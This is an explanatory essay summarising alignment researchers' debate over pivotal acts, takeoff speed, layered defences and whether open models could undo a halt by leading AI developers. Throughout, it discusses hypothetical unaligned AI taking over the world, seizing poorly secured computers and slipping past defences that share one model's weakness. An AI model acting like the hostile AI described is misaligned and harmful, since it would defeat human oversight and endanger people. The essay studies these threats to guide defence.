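Christiano wants aligned AI that can do many kinds of work, rather than AI designed around one chosen task. It would run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI could, so that the people using it could hold their own against a smaller group using unaligned AI. It would also work on alignment, help companies negotiate and enforce agreements, and help governments respond to new dangers. He describes the good outcome as "like humans but faster". The technical goal is then an alignment method that only slightly reduces an AI's abilities.

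*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that such systems would shorten the dangerous period without any single act being decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that might otherwise fuel an unaligned AI's explosive growth. Free energy means easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly protected computers that slightly weaker AI systems could secure before a hostile AI took them over.

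One commenter pointed out that this would also make a decisive act harder for a well-meaning developer. Weaker systems would already have taken the easy opportunities, so an AI built for such an act would need to be about as capable as the strongest unaligned AI.

Christiano also thinks it would be odd to use overwhelming force for something as limited as restricting powerful computers. A company with that much force could dictate everything else too, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects a more effective response from them than Yudkowsky does. He thinks persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

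Christiano holds this view without being generally optimistic about how people will cope. He thinks an AI takeover could be abrupt, and that AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it within years or even months. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

### When attackers have the advantage

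Bensinger replies that equal ability isn't enough if attack is easier than defence. An attacker may need to succeed only once, as when exploiting a flaw in software. Even if people could make aligned AI exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned AI, Bensinger thinks everyone would die unless somebody immediately used it to carry out a pivotal act.

Christiano answers that terrorists haven't found a way to kill everyone either. He expects the balance to shift gradually. As destructive technologies appear, people can build defences against them, pass laws and sign treaties. He thinks this will eventually require a strong world government, but he expects one to come from political change or conflict between states sooner than from an AI company taking over.

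By "gradually" Christiano means relative to the amount of thinking and work that gets done. Five years after AI transforms research, the world might have made as much progress as would now take thousands of years. If aligned AI systems did a fair share of that work, defenders would have had as long to think as attackers. But a parliament would still meet at its usual pace, and people would still need time to install equipment in buildings. His answer therefore works best if people let AI do much of the governing and building as well as the research.

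### Whether partial measures add up

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks the search for a single act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. He compares reducing the danger from AI to making a nuclear power station safe. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But engineers make plants safe mostly by changing many parts of them and adding layers of protection that keep a failure from spreading. Kulveit would similarly look for forces that push AI developers in a good direction. Profit could be one such force if aligned systems turn out to perform better.

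Suppose that there are five defences against a hostile AI and that each stops half of all attempts. If they work independently, the share of attempts that gets through is

0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

But if all five defences share a weakness, an attempt that gets past one may get past them all, and half of attempts may get through. In an intermediate case, a tenth of attempts can use a weakness that all five share, while the rest face independent defences. About 13% of attempts then get through (10% + 0.9 × 3%). Defences seem likely to share weaknesses if they rely on copies of one AI model.

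Even a 3% chance of success per attempt may be too high, because an attacker that can make 22 separate attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers therefore work best when a failed attempt leads people to find the attacker and shut it down.

Bensinger worries that spreading a plan over many institutions adds points of failure, delays and decisions by committee. If a plan needs five institutions to do their part and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 59%.

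Both calculations are right, but they apply to different kinds of process. Air filters in one country protect people there even if the neighbouring country has none, so each extra contribution adds protection. A halt to AI training fails if one large developer refuses, so each additional party makes failure more likely. Spreading the work over many institutions helps most when each contribution is useful without the others.

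Raemon said that many helpful-sounding plans wouldn't end the dangerous period even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it was worth asking how a plan would finally make the world safe, but said that small changes can add up. He gives a deliberately planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger thinks a large majority of humanity's hope lies in such an act.

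### How suddenly AI might improve

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy links this dispute to the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is fast enough, one developer will have a transformative AI while nobody else is close, and whatever that AI does will determine the future. In a slow takeoff, many similar systems will exist at once, so the future need not depend on any single act.

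Kosoy dislikes the term "pivotal act" because it assumes too much about what will happen. She prefers "AI defense system", which could mean one machine or a large network. In either case, researchers would have to align an AI capable enough for the system to work.

Christiano expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. Kosoy thinks that progress could be smooth and still accelerate suddenly if developers switched to an AI built specifically for self-improvement. She models each approach as a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date. For example, suppose that *t* is the time in years and that ordinary progress gives an ability of

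*x* = 10/(10 − *t*),

while the new approach gives

*x* = 2/(6 − *t*).

The new approach starts with a third of the ability of the old one, so for years it looks unimportant. After five years, both have reached an ability of 2 and developers switch. Ability then starts growing five times as fast, though it doesn't jump. The curve now becomes infinite after one more year instead of five. Kosoy's model shows that steady progress today isn't strong evidence against a fast takeoff. It doesn't show that a better approach exists, and no real AI would become infinitely capable.

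### What a narrow lead changes

A narrow lead supports Yudkowsky's view that a developer can't wait. A company two months ahead can't spend a year emulating brains, and every extra safety check uses up some of those two months. But a narrow lead also makes it harder to act alone, because rivals have AI that is nearly as good and can use it to detect and resist the attempt.

The value of a two-month lead depends on takeoff, and a lead that matters little now could become decisive later even if it gets no longer. In the example above, a rival two months behind has 97% of the leader's ability when the leader switches approaches. When the leader's curve is two months from infinity, the rival has only half the leader's ability, and a month later it has only a third.

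Closely matched developers also fit Christiano's picture, in which a hostile AI would face others of similar strength. This is reassuring only if some of the others are aligned. If every company trains AI in much the same way, the AIs could all have the same fault.

A narrow lead also makes an agreement among a few companies less useful. If the leading developers stopped and open models kept improving at their present rate, the open models would catch up in about four months. They might slow down, though, if they depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an article on whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the leaders this way. If these companies mostly can't advance without distillation, a halt by the leaders would last much longer than four months. Otherwise, the halt would soon need the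 agreement of every group able to train a model that strong, and nobody could recall models people had already downloaded.
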